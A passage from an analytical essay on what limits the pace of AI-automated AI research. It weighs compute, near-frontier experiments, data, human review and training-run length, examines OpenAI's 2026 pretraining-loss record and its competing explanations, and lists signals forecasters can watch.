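A more specific objection is that progress depends only on near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs. If an experiment has to use 1% of a company's chips to be informative, the company can run only 100 at a time, however efficient its algorithms become. In one of their two estimates, Whitfill and Wu found that labour couldn't replace such experiments, though that result depends on a poorly supported assumption about research compute.

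Davidson replies that companies may be able to predict large-scale results from ever smaller tests. Also, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck but not against a partial one. Many more people worked on AI by the end of the decade, and their labour could have made up for the missing experiments. The leading companies may also have kept up their own number of large experiments by taking a growing share of the world's chips.

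Another objection is that some algorithms help mainly in large models, so past estimates of algorithmic progress may include gains that appeared only because training runs kept growing. Training runs couldn't keep growing on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before training runs have grown much.

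Davidson's made-up example shows why a small effect could still matter. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. They are only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations. In the models Davidson discusses, an explosion requires algorithmic efficiency to grow faster than research inputs. If this company's inputs tripled over the year, it would meet that requirement only if efficiency were measured at the 2026 scale.

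Data could also be a limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per run, so the balance may differ at the largest scale. If it is similar there, forecasts based only on labour and compute leave out an important input.

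The acceleration at Anthropic has changed Davidson's view of compute only slightly. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the twofold speed-up that METR found as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. The speed-up doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace, because even a cap of six times would leave plenty of room for a doubling.

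The speed-up may have come from a change in training methods rather than from AI labour. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page of comments begun in 2024), the LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores made a similar jump in late 2025, which may have been the same change arriving later. If so, Anthropic's acceleration would be weak evidence on whether labour can replace compute. METR, however, thinks AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, though outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

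### How long each limit might last

Human review is probably the easiest limit to remove, since a company can decide to require less of it, as the company studied by He and colleagues did. Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If the laboratory in the opening example let AI approve half of its improvements, its reviewers could support a pace of 3 instead of 1.5. With flat compute, the pace would be 2.1, and a forecast that treated the review cap as permanent would be too low.

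However, approving changes faster helps only if the changes are good. Careless approvals let errors into the next model, which lowers the share of each gain that survives (*χ* in Burtsev's formula). Companies or governments might also keep human review even after AI reviewers become reliable, to keep people in control. Review would then remain a limit while the policy lasted.

Compute takes longer to add because somebody has to build the chips and data centres, although a company can immediately move chips from serving customers to research. With Greenblatt's weights, if research compute keeps tripling every year, that alone would make research 2.7 times as fast after two years, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If compute grows by only 50% a year, research would be 1.4 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the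 wider economy, could slow the growth of compute. But better AI could raise economic output and so help pay for more chips.

Spending more money does less to shorten a training run. Many of the calculations in a run have to wait for earlier ones, so, as Trammell notes, extra chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes technical advances such as faster chips. LessWrong user gw (2026) reports in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates for the largest runs are three to four months. If every new model needs a four-month run and help from the finished previous model, a company can produce at most three generations a year.

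Burtsev's model gives a similar minimum. However fast research becomes, a small gain in capability takes at least *τ* × ln 2 ÷ ln *R* to double, where *τ* is the time an improvement takes to produce a better AI researcher. If *R* is 1.5 and *τ* is six months, the minimum doubling time is about ten months. Halving *τ* would cut this to about five months. Companies can probably reduce *τ*, and so lower the minimum, by updating existing models between large runs.

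It is harder to tell how much judgement limits progress. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, newer models did better where researchers had made a poor choice, but models seldom improved on good choices. It is too early to assume that models can choose a whole research programme. If they learn to, progress could speed up more than it would from removing the review limit, because better choices would also save compute and leave fewer poor candidates awaiting review.

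### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, provides recent evidence on the pace of research. It reports pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first main stage of training, for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

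overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, these models gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

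*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. It finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

A larger training run, better data, a new algorithm or the repair of an old fault can all lower pretraining loss, so the record doesn't show that research became seven times as fast. We also can't tell from it which of these changed or whether AI agents were responsible.

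In gw's view, the sudden fall came mostly from clearing a backlog. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research, and then used compute that had been available all along.

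Suppose a company makes research progress at a constant rate but can't use any of it for two years. It then adopts the whole backlog over six months, along with the new improvements from those six months. That is two and a half years of progress in half a year, five times the normal rate, although its researchers are no faster than before. Adoption returns to the normal rate once the backlog is gone. If AI-assisted research caused the fall in loss instead, the fast rate could continue or even increase.

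To decide between these explanations, forecasters would need to know how much compute OpenAI used to train each model and when it discovered the model's main improvements. If many of the improvements dated from 2024, that would support gw's account, but if most were only weeks old, the research loop itself would be the more likely cause.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The test dataset is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability show no such break. METR tentatively attributes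 the discrepancy to differences in how well models use extra output tokens.

Loss also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models improved a great deal. This fits Davidson's argument that progress can continue by one route when another is blocked, although reinforcement learning also needs plenty of compute.

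The record may eventually lead to a new limit. Pachocki proposed that developers use loss and other measurements to pace themselves. As Kaplan describes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each company would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, or use the pause to find better ways to train. They could then move ahead quickly once the limit was lifted, much as gw thinks OpenAI did in 2026.

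### Signs to watch

A forecaster can't observe the bottleneck directly but can watch for two measures that used to rise together and have started to separate.

- If researcher uplift rises while R&D compute stays flat, expect progress to speed up by less than the uplift. Greenblatt's weights predict a pace 46% faster for every doubling. If an uplift that goes from 4 to 8 brings only about 13%, the elasticity is probably near 0.5, and better agents will add little until more chips arrive.
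- If completed experiments rise while lasting improvements stay flat, expect little from additional agents. A growing stock of good candidates awaiting a decision would point to review or adoption, and a low yield in sound tests would point to poor ideas.
- If the share of changes approved by AI rises while later repairs stay flat, expect the limit on human review to disappear quickly. Forecasts that depend on it should then assume a faster pace.
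- If gains in small tests rise while gains in full-size models stay flat, expect near-frontier experiments to become the scarce input. Companies with the largest clusters would then pull ahead.
- If the number of agents rises while the variety of their approaches stays flat, expect more duplicated work and smaller gains from each new batch of agents.
- If pretraining keeps improving quickly while the supply of new pretraining ideas stays flat, expect the improvement to slow down once the company has used up its backlog.
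- If research output rises while the time between large training runs stays flat, expect each new model to be a bigger step up from the last, without new models arriving more often.
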